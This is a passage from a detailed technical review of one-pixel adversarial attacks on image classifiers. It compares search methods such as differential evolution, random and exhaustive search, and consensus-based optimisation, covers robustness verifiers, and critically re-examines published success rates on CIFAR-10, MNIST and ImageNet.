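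Wang, Sun and Wang (2020), in *Visualizing One Pixel Attack Using Adversarial Maps*, recorded where one-pixel attacks succeeded and with what confidence. The pixels where attacks succeeded formed connected regions, which agrees with the locality analysis. Attacks were more likely to succeed on pixels in areas of high saliency.

Kotyan and Vargas (2021) tested the hypothesis directly in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, comparing saliency maps before and after attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet. They also used Grad-CAM, which maps the areas of a convolutional layer that contribute most to a given class. After a pixel attack, the maps for the correct class hardly changed, while those for the wrong class became concentrated on the altered pixel or moved away from it. When an attack slightly changed every pixel, the saliency spread out instead. They concluded that the attacks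 divert the network's attention, and suggested that such differences explain why a defence can stop one kind of attack and fail against another.

The evidence is a set of example pictures, with no sample size or rate. It is also partly circular, because if changing a pixel raised the wrong class's score, that class's output will often be sensitive to that pixel. A bright spot there on the saliency map may only reflect that the attack worked. A stronger test would use saliency maps of unaltered pictures to predict which pixels can be changed to fool the network, then count how often the predictions are right.

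### Object, background and resolution

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, produced counts by splitting pictures into foreground and background. They used GrabCut software, with some manual help, to separate the object from its surroundings in 500 CIFAR-10 test pictures per network. They then ran differential evolution three times, once letting it change one pixel anywhere, once only in the foreground, and once only in the background.

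| Network | Any pixel | Foreground only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 12.8% | 11.8% | 6.2% |
| Network-in-Network | 21.0% | 19.2% | 9.8% |
| VGG-16 | 43.4% | 41.6% | 18.2% |

Restricting the attack to the object barely reduced its success rate, while restricting it to the background cut the rate by half or more. The researchers also found that the attack succeeded more often on the object than on the background in three ImageNet networks, and concluded that regions with more meaningful content are more vulnerable.

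The comparison of success rates in the foreground and background did not allow for the size of the two regions. If the object fills two thirds of a picture, the foreground has twice as many pixels as the background and a better chance of containing one that works, even if every pixel is equally sensitive. Differential evolution also favours the larger region, because it spreads its 400 starting candidates over the whole picture and wastes those that fall outside the permitted region.

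On VGG-16, the foreground and background rates add up to 59.8%, but only 43.4% of pictures were vulnerable anywhere. If the searches missed nothing, 16.4% of pictures were vulnerable in both regions, or nine tenths of those vulnerable in the background. That fraction is over eight tenths on the other two networks. Pictures that are vulnerable in the background are therefore usually vulnerable in the foreground too, as one would expect if they lie close to a decision boundary.

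Kügler, Distergoft and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples*, had already used an exhaustive experiment to find vulnerable pixels away from the object. They reduced a medical problem, estimating the angle of a surgical instrument, to a white line through the centre of a black picture. A network had to say whether the line's angle was between 0 and 40 degrees. They generated every possible picture at five sizes, from 16 by 16 to 80 by 80 pixels, and with three angle steps. They trained five small networks on each of these 15 sets, and all 75 networks classified all of their pictures correctly.

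The researchers then flipped every pixel of every picture, one at a time. The largest set had 10,998 pictures of 6,400 pixels each, which gave about 70 million altered pictures. They chose this approach because, they report, optimisation did not work on black-and-white pictures. All 75 networks were vulnerable, but only for lines close to 0 or 40 degrees, where the correct answer changes. Most of the successful flips were some distance from the line. Because the lines are symmetrical about the centre, two valid pictures always differ in at least two pixels, so no single flip could turn one valid picture into another.

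The training data may explain why distant pixels affected the output. It contained no pictures of a line with a stray white pixel beside it, so it did not determine how the networks would respond to one. Kügler and colleagues similarly argued that the altered pictures lie just outside the set the networks had learned, but they left the causes to later work.

The share of flips that succeeded fell as the pictures got larger. Each output of the last pooling layer in these networks has a receptive field of 10 by 10 pixels, which is 39% of the smallest pictures and less than 2% of the largest. In a larger picture, one pixel therefore affects a much smaller part of what reaches the final layers, which would explain the trend. But the largest pictures also have 25 times as many pixels to flip as the smallest, so a lower share of successful flips can still mean that as many pictures, or more, have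 at least one pixel whose flip succeeds.

Morshed and colleagues write in their 2026 review that low resolution and shallow networks both make the vulnerability worse, but they present this as background theory, without figures. The experiment with line pictures supports only the claim about resolution, and only for the share of flips. All 75 networks had the same two convolutional layers, each followed by max pooling, so the experiment can't separate the effects of depth or pooling from the effect of picture size.

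## Random, exhaustive and other searches compared with differential evolution, 2018–2026

Random search is the natural baseline for differential evolution. If random changes fooled a network almost as often, vulnerable pixels would be common and the choice of algorithm would matter little. Su and colleagues made this comparison on the Kaggle images, the noisy set on which their attack had its highest success rates.

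### The random baseline and its two budgets

The random search gave a randomly chosen pixel a random colour and checked whether the label changed. It then tried again from the original picture.

| Kaggle pictures, any wrong label | AllConv | Network-in-Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 49.70% | 41.72% | 15.57% |
| Differential evolution | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 19.01 | 31.13 | 47.96 |

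Su and colleagues call differential evolution 19.01%, 31.13% and 47.96% "more efficient" than random search, but these are differences in percentage points. Differential evolution fooled AllConv with 1.4 times as many pictures as random search did, Network-in-Network with 1.7 times as many and VGG16 with 4.1 times as many.

How much credit differential evolution deserves depends on how many guesses the random search had. Su and colleagues write that it made 100 tries per picture, but then that both methods used 80,000 evaluations.

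If the random search made 100 tries, differential evolution made far more, with up to 363,600 queries over its nine searches per picture. Each search began with 400 random candidates, four times as many guesses as the whole baseline, before evolving any of them. If one change in 1,000 moves a picture to a given class, 400 guesses find such a change 33% of the time and 100 guesses only 10%. The number of queries alone could then explain the gap in the table.

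If only one in 115,000 possible changes to a picture fools the network, random search has an even chance of finding one in 80,000 tries. On VGG16, differential evolution succeeded on at least 48% of the pictures where random search found nothing, so working changes to most of the pictures it succeeded on would have been about that rare or rarer. Much of its success would then be due to the evolution step, although the two searches' budgets still wouldn't be equal.

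The figure of 80,000 is twice 400 × 100, so Su and colleagues may have counted both the parents and the children in each of 100 generations. But they mention the 100 tries twice, and they conclude from the random search's results that vulnerable pixels are "quite common" on AllConv and Network-in-Network. That conclusion makes sense after 100 tries but not after 80,000, because so long a search can succeed on a picture with very few working changes. If the random search had only 100 tries, as seems more likely, its results are good evidence that vulnerable pixels are common but poor evidence that differential evolution is better than guessing.

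Random search also produced more confident errors on AllConv than differential evolution did, averaging 87.73% against 79.40%. Random search kept the highest wrong-class probability from all its tries, whereas differential evolution stopped once the target class passed a threshold. The random-search average also covers only the images that were easy enough to fool by chance.

### Trying every pixel and every value

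The result of a complete search doesn't depend on chance, but at the speed of Alatalo and colleagues' exhaustive maps, trying all 17.2 billion one-pixel changes to a single CIFAR-10 picture would take about six days. A smaller network would be faster, but hardly fast enough to search hundreds of pictures this way.

Greyscale pictures are much easier to search exhaustively, since each pixel has a single value. An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 pixels and 256 grey levels, so there are 200,704 possible one-pixel changes. Nam and Kil (2023), in *AESOP*, tried all of them on each of the 10,000 MNIST test pictures, for three convolutional networks. The network they describe in most detail misclassified 0.22% of the unaltered digits, and changing one pixel could change its label on 216 pictures (2.16%). On all three networks, the share of pictures vulnerable to the attack was three to ten times the error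 rate on unaltered pictures.

About 95% of the vulnerable pixels lay in horizontal or vertical runs of at least two, and about 99% worked over at least five consecutive grey levels. The two outermost rings of the picture contained less than 4% of them. Nam and Kil therefore tested only one grey level in ten and skipped the edge, and still found 99.1% of the attacks in a tenth of the time. That percentage seems to be a share of pictures, since 214 out of 216 is 99.1%. When they also skipped every second pixel in one direction, the time fell to 1/22 but they found only 89.4%.

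Nam and Kil argue that differential evolution misses attacks because it explores only part of the space. This must be true of some pictures, but they didn't run differential evolution on the same digits, so their experiment doesn't show how many attacks it would have missed.

### Eight extreme colours

For colour pictures, a much shorter list may be almost as good. If each of the three channels can only be 0 or 255, a pixel has eight possible colours: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, magenta and cyan. Trying all eight at every pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture takes 8,192 queries, fewer than the 12,400 to 20,000 that differential evolution needed on average for one successful search. Those 8,192 queries cover all nine wrong classes at once, because each query returns every class's probability. Nine failed searches by differential evolution take 44 times as many queries.

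If the gap between a wrong class's score and the right one's changed linearly with the colour, it would always be largest at a corner, because the best value for each channel would be at one end of its range. This is a reason to expect corners to work well, but real networks are not linear, so on some pictures only an intermediate colour may work.

*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) describes CornerSearch, an attack that starts by trying each of the 8,192 changes on this list and stops if any of them alters the label. Otherwise, it ranks them by how far each moves the scores towards a wrong class and tries random combinations of the top 100, first two at a time, then three, and so on up to 50. It favours higher-ranked changes, so the best is 199 times as likely to be picked as the hundredth. All the candidates for one round can go through the network together,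 which makes this faster than an evolutionary search, where each generation depends on the last.

One attack succeeded on 99.56% of the pictures that a Network-in-Network had classified correctly among the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. It changed a median of two pixels and a mean of 2.75. Three attacks that use the network's gradients needed medians of 11, 12 and 47 pixels on the same network.

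Croce and Hein's averages don't separate out the pictures fooled by changing a single pixel, but their median was above one pixel, so at most half of the successful attacks needed only one. Corner colours alone therefore fooled at most about half of the pictures with one pixel, which is compatible with the 35.20% that differential evolution achieved on Su and colleagues' version of the same design. This doesn't show what share of the attacks found by differential evolution the corners would recover. Croce and Hein also write that their method does better than "sophisticated evolutionary algorithms", but none of the five rival attacks in their comparison is evolutionary.

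The MNIST results offer some indirect support. Nam and Kil suggest that the vulnerable values form long runs because an attack succeeds once the pixel passes some threshold. If so, pure black or pure white would usually work wherever any grey level does. But they didn't count how many runs reached either end of the scale, and a single grey channel is a simpler case than colour.

### Finding the pixel first and the colour second

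In 2024 the group behind the MNIST search published an attack on CIFAR-10 that tries every pixel position but not every colour. It first tests each of the 1,024 pixels by setting every channel to whichever end of the range is farther from its current value. It then keeps the 30 pixels that raise the target class's probability most, and improves the colour of each in turn by following the gradient of that probability for up to 50 steps.

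The attack has three modes. The rapid mode stops at the first success, the strong mode looks for the most confident wrong answer, and the imperceptible mode looks for the colour closest to the original. In one example, an ordinary attack moved the colour of a pixel in a picture of a horse by a distance of 109, and the picture was classified as "airplane" with a probability of 0.81. The strong mode reached 0.90 at a distance of 217, and the imperceptible mode reached 0.51 at a distance of 4. The horse is unusual, since the imperceptible mode needed average distances between 76 and 113 on the six networks over all the pictures compared. Most of these one-pixel attacks therefore require a substantial change of colour.

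The researchers compared their attack with differential evolution at its full 400 candidates and 100 generations, and with OPA2D, a 2021 hybrid that picks 30 sensitive pixels and uses differential evolution only for the colours. They ran all three on 100 correctly classified test pictures per network.

| Network | Differential evolution | OPA2D | Extreme colours, then gradient | Speed-up of strong mode over differential evolution |
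|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 32% | 32% | 32% | 6.1 times |
| LeNet | 64% | 65% | 65% | 6.1 times |
| Pure CNN | 20% | 19% | 19% | 5.6 times |
| Network-in-Network | 30% | 29% | 29% | 5.7 times |
| DenseNet | 25% | 25% | 25% | 4.0 times |
| Wide ResNet | 25% | 25% | 26% | 3.7 times |

On every network, the three success rates are within one picture of each other, even though one of the searches doesn't use evolution. This is the best evidence on how much of the result is due to differential evolution. Kondratyuk's earlier rates for networks of the same designs and accuracies, between 13% and 63%, are also close to these, allowing for the small samples of 100 pictures per network in both tests. The share of pictures on which a one-pixel change can fool the network seems to depend mainly on the network and the pictures. All three searches could still miss the same successful attacks, since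 they all start from the probabilities and favour large changes of colour.

In the table, a search over thirty pixels chosen by their response to an extreme colour matched a search over all 1,024. Extreme colours therefore at least identify the right pixels, even when the attack ends up using a different colour.

The researchers looked for an explanation in the shape of the search space. They varied the red, green and blue values of promising pixels and recorded how the target class's probability changed. In the example they show, the surface was smooth, with fewer than ten local peaks even in the roughest slice. Differential evolution is designed for surfaces with a great many peaks, where a search that follows the slope would get stuck. Finding the colour is therefore easy once the position is known, and the 1,024 positions are few enough to try one by one.

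Computing an exact gradient requires the network's weights, although the researchers describe the attack as black-box. An attacker without the weights could estimate the gradient with three extra queries per step, one for each channel, but the attack would be somewhat slower.

### Programs that choose the next query

An attacker may be limited to a few thousand queries, in which case even 8,192 is too many. *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, 2023) addresses this by having a computer write the attack, starting from a sketch, which is a program with blanks. The paper's tool, OPPSLA, fills the blanks with conditions on the image's pixels and the classifier's output, using a set of training images to find conditions that suit the classifier under attack.

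There are too many possible conditions to try them all, so OPPSLA uses a random search inspired by the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The search randomly changes the current version and keeps the new one if it needs fewer queries. It sometimes keeps a worse version to avoid getting stuck.

Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen tested the resulting programs on several deep networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They report a success rate comparable to that of the best existing attacks, often with a tenth of the queries. The programs also worked on classifiers other than the one they were written for. Differential evolution, by contrast, starts from scratch for every image and network.

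OPPSLA saves queries overall only if the attacker has many images to alter, because it also uses queries to test candidate programs on a classifier. An attacker who can run these tests on their own network, then use the resulting program on someone else's, avoids sending most of these extra queries to the target.

Trying candidates in a better order can save queries without raising the success rate. A search that keeps trying the 8,192 corner changes until one works or none are left succeeds on the same pictures in any order. If only one change works on a picture, a random order needs about 4,100 queries on average to reach it, while a good order might need a few hundred. If none works, every order uses all 8,192.

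### Other optimisers

Su and colleagues expected better optimisers to raise their success rates, but did not test this. They named adaptive versions of differential evolution, which adjust their own settings as they run, and CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and reshapes it around those that did well. Other researchers have since tried many algorithms. Morshed and colleagues cite an attack modelled on bees, and *A Comparative Analysis of Evolutionary Adversarial One-Pixel Attacks* (Clare, Marques and Correia, 2024) compares evolutionary methods. An adaptive form of differential evolution had a higher success rate than the standard form on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, according to its designers. The next section covers a 2025 comparison of optimisers on ImageNet.

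Zhou et al. (2022), in *Optimizing One-pixel Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, considered the existing attacks unusable because they took too much computation and time, and studied how the choice of optimiser and starting positions affects the number of queries. Reducing queries is a more promising goal than raising the success rate, since the close agreement in the table above suggests that a better optimiser would not fool many more CIFAR-10 pictures.

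### The authors' five-pixel follow-up

Differential evolution can use any fitness function, including one that penalises visible changes. This advantage matters more when the attacker also wants to hide the change, because corner colours are very conspicuous.

In *Attacking convolutional neural network using differential evolution*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai let the search change five pixels and added a penalty proportional to the total change in colour. They prioritised a small change over a successful attack. They counted the untargeted attack as successful whenever the network's prediction changed, even if the original prediction had been wrong.

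They also tested different scale factors and restored the crossover step that they had left out of the one-pixel attack, adapting it to images. A child solution could inherit its parent's pixel positions, colours, both, or neither. Crossover on positions lets a child keep a promising pixel and try a new colour there.

The formula in this paper again has the plus sign, a + F · (b + c), but Su and colleagues describe the child as one candidate plus the scaled difference between two others. This supports the view that the plus sign in the early versions of the one-pixel paper was a misprint.

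| | AllConv | Network-in-Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-pixel attack with penalty, success rate | 78.24% | 72.29% | 61.28% |
| Average confidence | 99.85% | 88.68% | 73.07% |
| Average colour change per channel, five pixels | 14.76 | 20.44 | 22.98 |
| Average colour change per channel, one-pixel attack | 123 | 133 | 145 |

Each pixel's colour changed by about a sixth to an eighth as much as in the one-pixel attack. If the averages are per altered pixel, the total change over all five pixels was also smaller, about 74 levels against 123 on AllConv. Such changes would be much harder to see than one bright dot. On ImageNet, the attack changed the labels of 31.87% of the validation pictures.

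The penalty probably made the attack fail on some pictures, since the authors' earlier five-pixel attack, which had no penalty, succeeded on 86.34% of the Kaggle pictures. The new rates are for the best setting they tried. If they chose that setting using the same pictures, the rates are slightly inflated.

### What a failed search cannot prove

A successful attack proves that a picture is vulnerable, and anyone can check it with a single query. A failed attack is only weak evidence that the picture is robust, because a search of 40,400 queries tests about one in 425,000 of the possible one-pixel changes to a CIFAR-10 picture.

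Random search at least allows a statistical statement. If a share s of all changes works, n random tries have a 5% chance of all failing when

s ≈ 3/n

After 40,400 random one-pixel changes have failed, one can be 95% confident that fewer than one change in 13,500 works, but about 1.3 million could still work. A failed run of differential evolution doesn't give even this much assurance, because its later candidates depend on the earlier ones and may cluster in a part of the picture where nothing works.

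Nam and Kil's exhaustive search on MNIST found no successful one-pixel attack for 97.84% of the digits. For the network they tested, those digits are safe from every one-pixel change that an ordinary image file can hold. The same certainty for colour pictures requires a verifier, a program that analyses whole sets of altered pictures at once.

The verifier takes one pixel at a time, keeps all the others fixed, and lets its three colour values range from 0 to 1. It then calculates a lower limit for the right class's lead over each other class. If every limit is above zero, no colour at that pixel can change the label. Repeating this for 1,024 pixels covers all 17.2 billion changes and every intermediate value. Because the calculation simplifies the network's non-linear functions, the limit is sometimes too low to prove that the pixel is safe. An exact solver then either proves that it is safe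 or finds a colour that changes the label.

Checking changes to several pixels is difficult because there are so many combinations. An MNIST picture has 784 single pixels but about 16 billion sets of four and 2.4 trillion sets of five. Yuval Shapira, Eran Avneri and Dana Drachsler-Cohen presented Calzone, a verifier that addresses this problem, at the SPLASH programming conference in 2023. If a network is safe when 20 particular pixels change freely, it is also safe when any five of them change. Calzone therefore checks larger blocks of pixels, chosen so that every small group lies inside at least one block.

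For example, if two pixels may change in a picture of seven, A to G, there are 21 possible pairs, but it is enough to check seven blocks of three, because each pair appears in exactly one of them: ABC, ADF, AEG, BDG, BEF, CDE and CFG. If Calzone can't prove that a block is safe, it divides the block into smaller ones, and it gives the exact solver any block reduced to the permitted number of changed pixels. For a one-pixel attack the blocks don't need to overlap, so 64 blocks of 16 would be enough for a CIFAR-10 picture if the network withstood changes to all 16 pixels of a block at once.

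Calzone often failed to finish within five hours when five pixels could change. In *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024) introduced CoVerD, a verifier that needs fewer blocks because it lets their sizes differ. On average, it was 2.8 times as fast as Calzone for four pixels and 5.1 times as fast for five, and within 42 minutes it proved some pictures safe against six-pixel changes.

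Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FocusBranch*, went further by reasoning about groups of changes that share some pixels and leave the others unspecified. In five-pixel tests, they verified 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, compared with 42.5% and 61.4% for the strongest earlier verifier. The average times were 75 and 151 seconds. Their guarantee holds as long as the exact solver is correct.

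Each of these proofs covers one picture and one network and requires the network's weights, so it is a tool for the classifier's owner, not for an outside attacker. Most of the tests used small greyscale pictures, and Deng and colleagues included only ten from CIFAR-10. But the one-pixel case is by far the easiest to verify. Running a verifier on the CIFAR-10 pictures for which differential evolution found no successful attack would give an exact success rate instead of a lower limit, if the network is small enough for the exact solver to finish.

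## Success rates on ImageNet and on newer networks, 2018–2026

In February 2018, Su, Vargas and Sakurai reported that changing one pixel changed AlexNet's label on 41.22% of the ImageNet photographs they attacked. In the 2019 versions of their paper, the rate is 16.04%. Other researchers later repeated the attack on 1,000 photographs and got 15.4%, so the lower figure is the better estimate.

### Two versions of one experiment

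Both versions describe an untargeted attack on BVLC AlexNet, a copy of AlexNet released by researchers at Berkeley. Most of the other details differ.

| | February 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 600 from the validation set | 150 from the test set |
| Preparation | resized to 227 by 227 | converted from JPEG to PNG, then resized to 227 by 227 with a nearest-neighbour filter |
| Success rate, any wrong label | 41.22% (41.23% in the results table) | 16.04% |
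| Average confidence | 5.52% (5.53% in the results table) | 22.91% |
| Average colour change per channel | 101 | 158 |
| Average queries | 25,600 | 25,600 |

With 600 pictures, the sampling error on a 41% rate is about four percentage points either way, so something in the experiment must have changed, but Su and colleagues don't say what.

The new passage on preparing the pictures suggests that preparation may have affected the results. ImageNet photographs are JPEG files of many sizes, and saving a file as JPEG again would smear a one-pixel change. Su and colleagues therefore converted the files to PNG, which stores every pixel exactly. They then used nearest-neighbour resizing, which gives each new pixel the colour of the closest old one, without averaging. They warn that another method, such as cropping each picture to its centre, could change both AlexNet's accuracy and the success rate,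 but they left that comparison for later. The two versions don't show how much of the 25-point fall came from the preparation and how much from the new pictures.

Parts of the 2018 account remain in the revised text. Su and colleagues give the new confidence of 22.91% and then discuss "the confidence of 5.53%". The average of 25,600 queries is also unchanged and probably comes from the 2018 run, since a new run on new pictures would be unlikely to reproduce it exactly. They also kept the conclusion that the attack "generalizes well to large size images", which was fair when the success rate was 41% but is doubtful at 16%.

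### What a winning class with 5.53% means

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a network that spread its probability evenly would give each class 0.1%. The top class can therefore have a low probability. If it has 5.53%, at least 18 other classes must share the remaining 94.47%, because none can have more than the top class.

Su and colleagues took the 5.53% to mean that one pixel could reduce AlexNet's output to an almost uniform distribution, but even the old figure didn't support this. At 5.53%, the top class has 55 times the uniform share, and about 20 classes could hold nearly all the probability while the other 980 have almost none. At 22.91%, it has 229 times the uniform share, and as few as four other classes could hold the rest, which is ordinary for an image that is hard to classify.

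The winning class's average probability of 5.53% is also strangely low. The search stopped once the true class fell below 5%, which set no upper limit on the winning class. If the winning class had reached 30% in one successful attack in ten, it would have had to average 2.8% in the other nine. AlexNet must therefore have given every class a low probability on nearly all of the roughly 247 images counted as successes, which would be unusual for a network that labels 57% of photographs correctly. A fault in how the images were fed to the network could explain both the low probabilities and the high success rate, but this is a guess.

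### AlexNet's mistakes and the size of the sample

AlexNet labelled 57.26% of unaltered pictures correctly, so it was wrong on about 43% before any attack. Su and colleagues therefore cannot have calculated the 16.04% success rate in the 2019 experiment by comparing the altered pictures with the real labels and including the existing mistakes. That method would have given a rate of at least about 43%.

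The 2018 rate of 41.22% is close enough to 43% to suggest that it consisted mostly of AlexNet's own mistakes. But the attack would also have changed some of the correct labels. If it worked on 16.04% of those, the total would have been

42.74% + 0.1604 × 57.26% = 51.9%

This is about ten points above the reported rate, so counting existing mistakes doesn't explain it either.

A different problem may affect the 2019 figure. The organisers of the ImageNet competition published labels for the validation pictures but not for the test pictures. If Su and colleagues used the test set, they probably treated AlexNet's prediction as the true label, as they did on the Kaggle set, which would tend to raise the success rate. But even if the 16.04% rate held for the pictures AlexNet classified correctly, attacking every picture would lower its accuracy only from 57.26% to 48.1%.

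The 2019 sample is also small. If 24 of the 150 pictures changed label, the rate is 16.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 23%. (This uses Wilson's formula, which suits small counts better than the approximation used earlier for Kondratyuk's results.) The count is uncertain because no whole number of pictures out of 150 gives the reported 16.04%. Among samples of up to 150, only 17 out of 106 rounds to that figure, so Su and colleagues may have left some pictures out.

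### One pixel among 51,529

A 227 by 227 ImageNet image has 51,529 pixels, about 50 times as many as the 1,024 in a CIFAR-10 image. A one-pixel attack on ImageNet therefore changes about a fiftieth as much of the image as one on CIFAR-10.

AlexNet's first-layer filters cover 11 by 11 pixels, so a single altered pixel is one of 121 under the filter. In the CIFAR-10 networks, it is one of nine or 25. An altered block of 7 by 7 pixels would fill about 40% of AlexNet's filter.

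Su and colleagues didn't raise the query limit for the larger ImageNet images, citing lack of time. The limit of 40,400 queries allows about 39 tries per pixel position in a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.8 in an ImageNet image, where the search can't test even one colour at every position. Raising the limit in proportion to image size would have taken about two million queries per image, or 300 million for the sample of 150.

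One pixel covers a smaller share of an ImageNet image than of a CIFAR-10 image, and the search tries a smaller share of the possible changes. Both lower the success rate, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes. The smaller area makes the attack weaker, but a longer search might find pixels that this one missed. The 16.04% success rate is therefore a lower limit, as the CIFAR-10 rates are, and is probably further below the true rate than they are.

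### Five optimisers on 1,000 photographs

In *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026) ran one-pixel attacks on AlexNet and two later convolutional networks, VGG-16-BN (VGG16 with batch normalisation) and Inception-v3. They used 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet pictures. The paper dates from 2025, and the figures below come from its September 2026 text.

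They wanted to test consensus-based optimisation, which, like differential evolution, keeps a population of candidates and needs no gradient. At each step it computes a weighted average of the candidates, the consensus point:

c = Σ x · exp(−α · f(x)) / Σ exp(−α · f(x))

Here f(x) is the loss to be lowered for candidate x, and α sets how much more weight better candidates get in the average. Each candidate then moves towards c and takes a random step, which is larger the farther the candidate is from c. The search therefore covers a wide area at first and narrows as the candidates gather around c. Roith and colleagues used 50 candidates and submitted ten to the network per step.

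Each candidate again has five numbers, now scaled between 0 and 1. The program multiplies the position numbers by 224, the width and height of the pictures, and rounds down to get the pixel's column and row. It then adds the colour numbers to the pixel and clips the result to the valid range. As written, this rule could only brighten a pixel, but the paper mentions −1 as well as +1 as possible values, so the colour numbers probably ranged from −1 to 1.

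The loss was the gap between the score of the true class and the highest score of any other class. The fitness function that Su and colleagues used on ImageNet could discard a successful attack, and this loss avoids that problem.

Roith and colleagues compared consensus-based optimisation with four other methods:

- Differential evolution, in the version supplied by Nevergrad, an open-source optimisation library.
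- Natural evolution strategy, which draws random samples around one current guess and uses their losses to estimate the gradient.
- Consensus hopping, which is similar but moves the guess to a weighted average of the samples.
- A (1+1) strategy with Cauchy noise, which keeps a single candidate, makes random changes that are usually small but occasionally huge, and accepts a change only if it helps.

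They allowed 10,000 queries per picture on Inception-v3 and VGG-16-BN, and 40,000 on AlexNet to match the original experiment.

| Success rate, any wrong label | Inception-v3 | VGG-16-BN | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential evolution | 7.1% | 11.1% | 15.4% |
| Consensus-based optimisation | 7.5% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| (1+1) with Cauchy noise | 4.3% | 4.8% | 5.9% |
| Consensus hopping | 2.4% | 3.8% | 1.8% |
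| Natural evolution strategy | 2.5% | 3.1% | 1.7% |

With 1,000 pictures, the 95% interval around 15.4% runs from about 13% to 18%, which includes 16.04% and is far below 41.22%. Roith and colleagues don't say whether they left out pictures that the networks mislabelled before the attack. They can't have counted these as successes, since AlexNet mislabels about 43% of pictures without any attack.

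The success rates for the newer networks are lower, but the attacks on them were limited to 10,000 queries, a quarter of the limit for AlexNet. Successful differential evolution attacks on AlexNet took 3,871 queries on average, so at most 39% of them needed more than 10,000. The AlexNet rate would therefore still have been at least 9.4% under the smaller limit. One-pixel attacks probably succeed more often on AlexNet than on Inception-v3, but under the same limit AlexNet's rate could be higher or lower than VGG-16-BN's.

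The 16.04% success rate that later papers quote for ImageNet was measured only on AlexNet. Differential evolution succeeded less than half as often on Inception-v3, though it used fewer queries.

### How many queries the successes took

For each optimiser and network, the next table gives the mean and median number of queries for successful attacks, and the mean over all attacks, where a failure uses the full limit.

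| Queries per picture | Inception-v3 | VGG-16-BN | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential evolution | 1,367 / 503 / 9,378 | 1,555 / 386 / 9,063 | 3,871 / 785 / 34,420 |
| Consensus-based optimisation | 1,131 / 260 / 9,325 | 1,257 / 285 / 9,038 | 3,475 / 310 / 34,513 |
| (1+1) with Cauchy noise | 32 / 28 / 9,571 | 30 / 24 / 9,502 | 561 / 18 / 37,673 |
| Consensus hopping | 1,376 / 1,021 / 9,840 | 1,693 / 1,251 / 9,731 | 2,237 / 1,225 / 39,306 |
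| Natural evolution strategy | 1,543 / 1,225 / 9,835 | 1,462 / 1,021 / 9,782 | 1,417 / 52 / 39,329 |

Over all attacks, the Cauchy strategy used more queries than differential evolution on every network. It looks very fast when only successful attacks are counted, but Roith and colleagues point out that this comparison is biased, because the more successful optimisers also solve harder images, which raises their averages.

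The vulnerable pictures differ greatly in how many queries they take. Consensus-based optimisation succeeded on half of its vulnerable AlexNet pictures within 310 queries, fewer than the 400 starting candidates in Su and colleagues' search. Many different changes must therefore work on those pictures. The mean number of queries is eleven times the median, so a minority of pictures took many thousands.

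On AlexNet, Roith and colleagues' successful attacks with differential evolution took 3,871 queries on average, compared with the 25,600 that Su and colleagues reported. Different stopping rules probably explain much of this gap. Roith and colleagues stopped as soon as the label changed, but Su and colleagues continued until the probability of the true class fell below 5%, which may take many more generations.

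### A loss with little structure

Roith and colleagues took one attack, kept the colour it had found, and plotted the loss for every position of the pixel. They describe this landscape as only weakly structured. An optimiser that combines or follows good candidates needs good positions to be near each other or form some pattern. When there is little pattern, finding one good position gives it little guidance on where to look next.

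By contrast, the CIFAR-10 experiments with extreme colours found that the loss changed smoothly with colour once the position was fixed. Finding the position is therefore the hard part of a one-pixel attack on a large image.

This helps explain the poor results of the two methods that estimate a gradient. Unless Roith and colleagues changed their usual setting for this test, both methods drew their samples with a spread of 0.001, or about a fifth of a pixel. Roughly two thirds of the samples would then land on the same pixel as the current guess and most of the rest on its immediate neighbours. They would give a good deal of information about the colour but almost none about distant positions.

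The success rates of differential evolution and consensus-based optimisation differ by at most 0.4 points on each network, which is well within chance variation. Three searches also agreed closely on CIFAR-10, but one of them tried every position. Neither ImageNet search did, so both could have missed successful attacks on the same pictures. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the measured rates are close to the true ones.

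A complete search over the eight extreme colours would settle part of this. Roith and colleagues note that it takes 2³ × 224², or 401,408, queries per picture, and that an optimiser allowed more queries would do worse than trying everything. The complete search needs ten times as many queries as the AlexNet limit allowed and 40 times as many as the limit for the other two networks.

### One pixel against a faint pattern

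Roith and colleagues found one-pixel attacks "considerably harder" than their other attacks. In another test, they let the same optimiser change every pixel by at most 0.05 of the range, or about 13 levels out of 255. It searched for a coarse pattern and enlarged it to cover the picture, which kept the number of variables small.

| Consensus-based optimisation, at most 10,000 queries | Inception-v3 | VGG-16-BN |
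|---|---|---|
| One pixel, any colour: attacks that failed | 92.5% | 89.0% |
| Faint pattern over the whole picture: attacks that failed | 1.5% | 0.01% |
| Faint pattern: median queries for a success | 120 | 10 |

The pattern test used 10,000 pictures and the one-pixel test used 1,000, but this difference hardly matters when the gaps are this large. An attacker who can alter the whole picture would have little reason to change only one pixel.

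Roith and colleagues varied the number of pixels changed in 100 pictures with AlexNet and found that allowing more pixels raised the success rate. In one example, a two-pixel attack changed the label from "cup", at 27.1%, to "consommé", at 37.3%, which they acknowledge is not an extreme mistake. Many of the 1,000 classes are similar to one another, and a success rate counts a change from "cup" to "consommé" the same as a change from "cup" to a truck.

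### Five pixels on ResNet-50

*Pixle* (2022) introduced an attack that rearranges an image's existing pixels and compared it with the attack by Su and colleagues. The latter is listed as "OnePixel" in the results table, but it changed five pixels in this comparison, so its figures are not one-pixel success rates.

| Network and pictures | Success rate with five pixels | Iterations |
|---|---|---|
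| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 64.7% | 5,125 |
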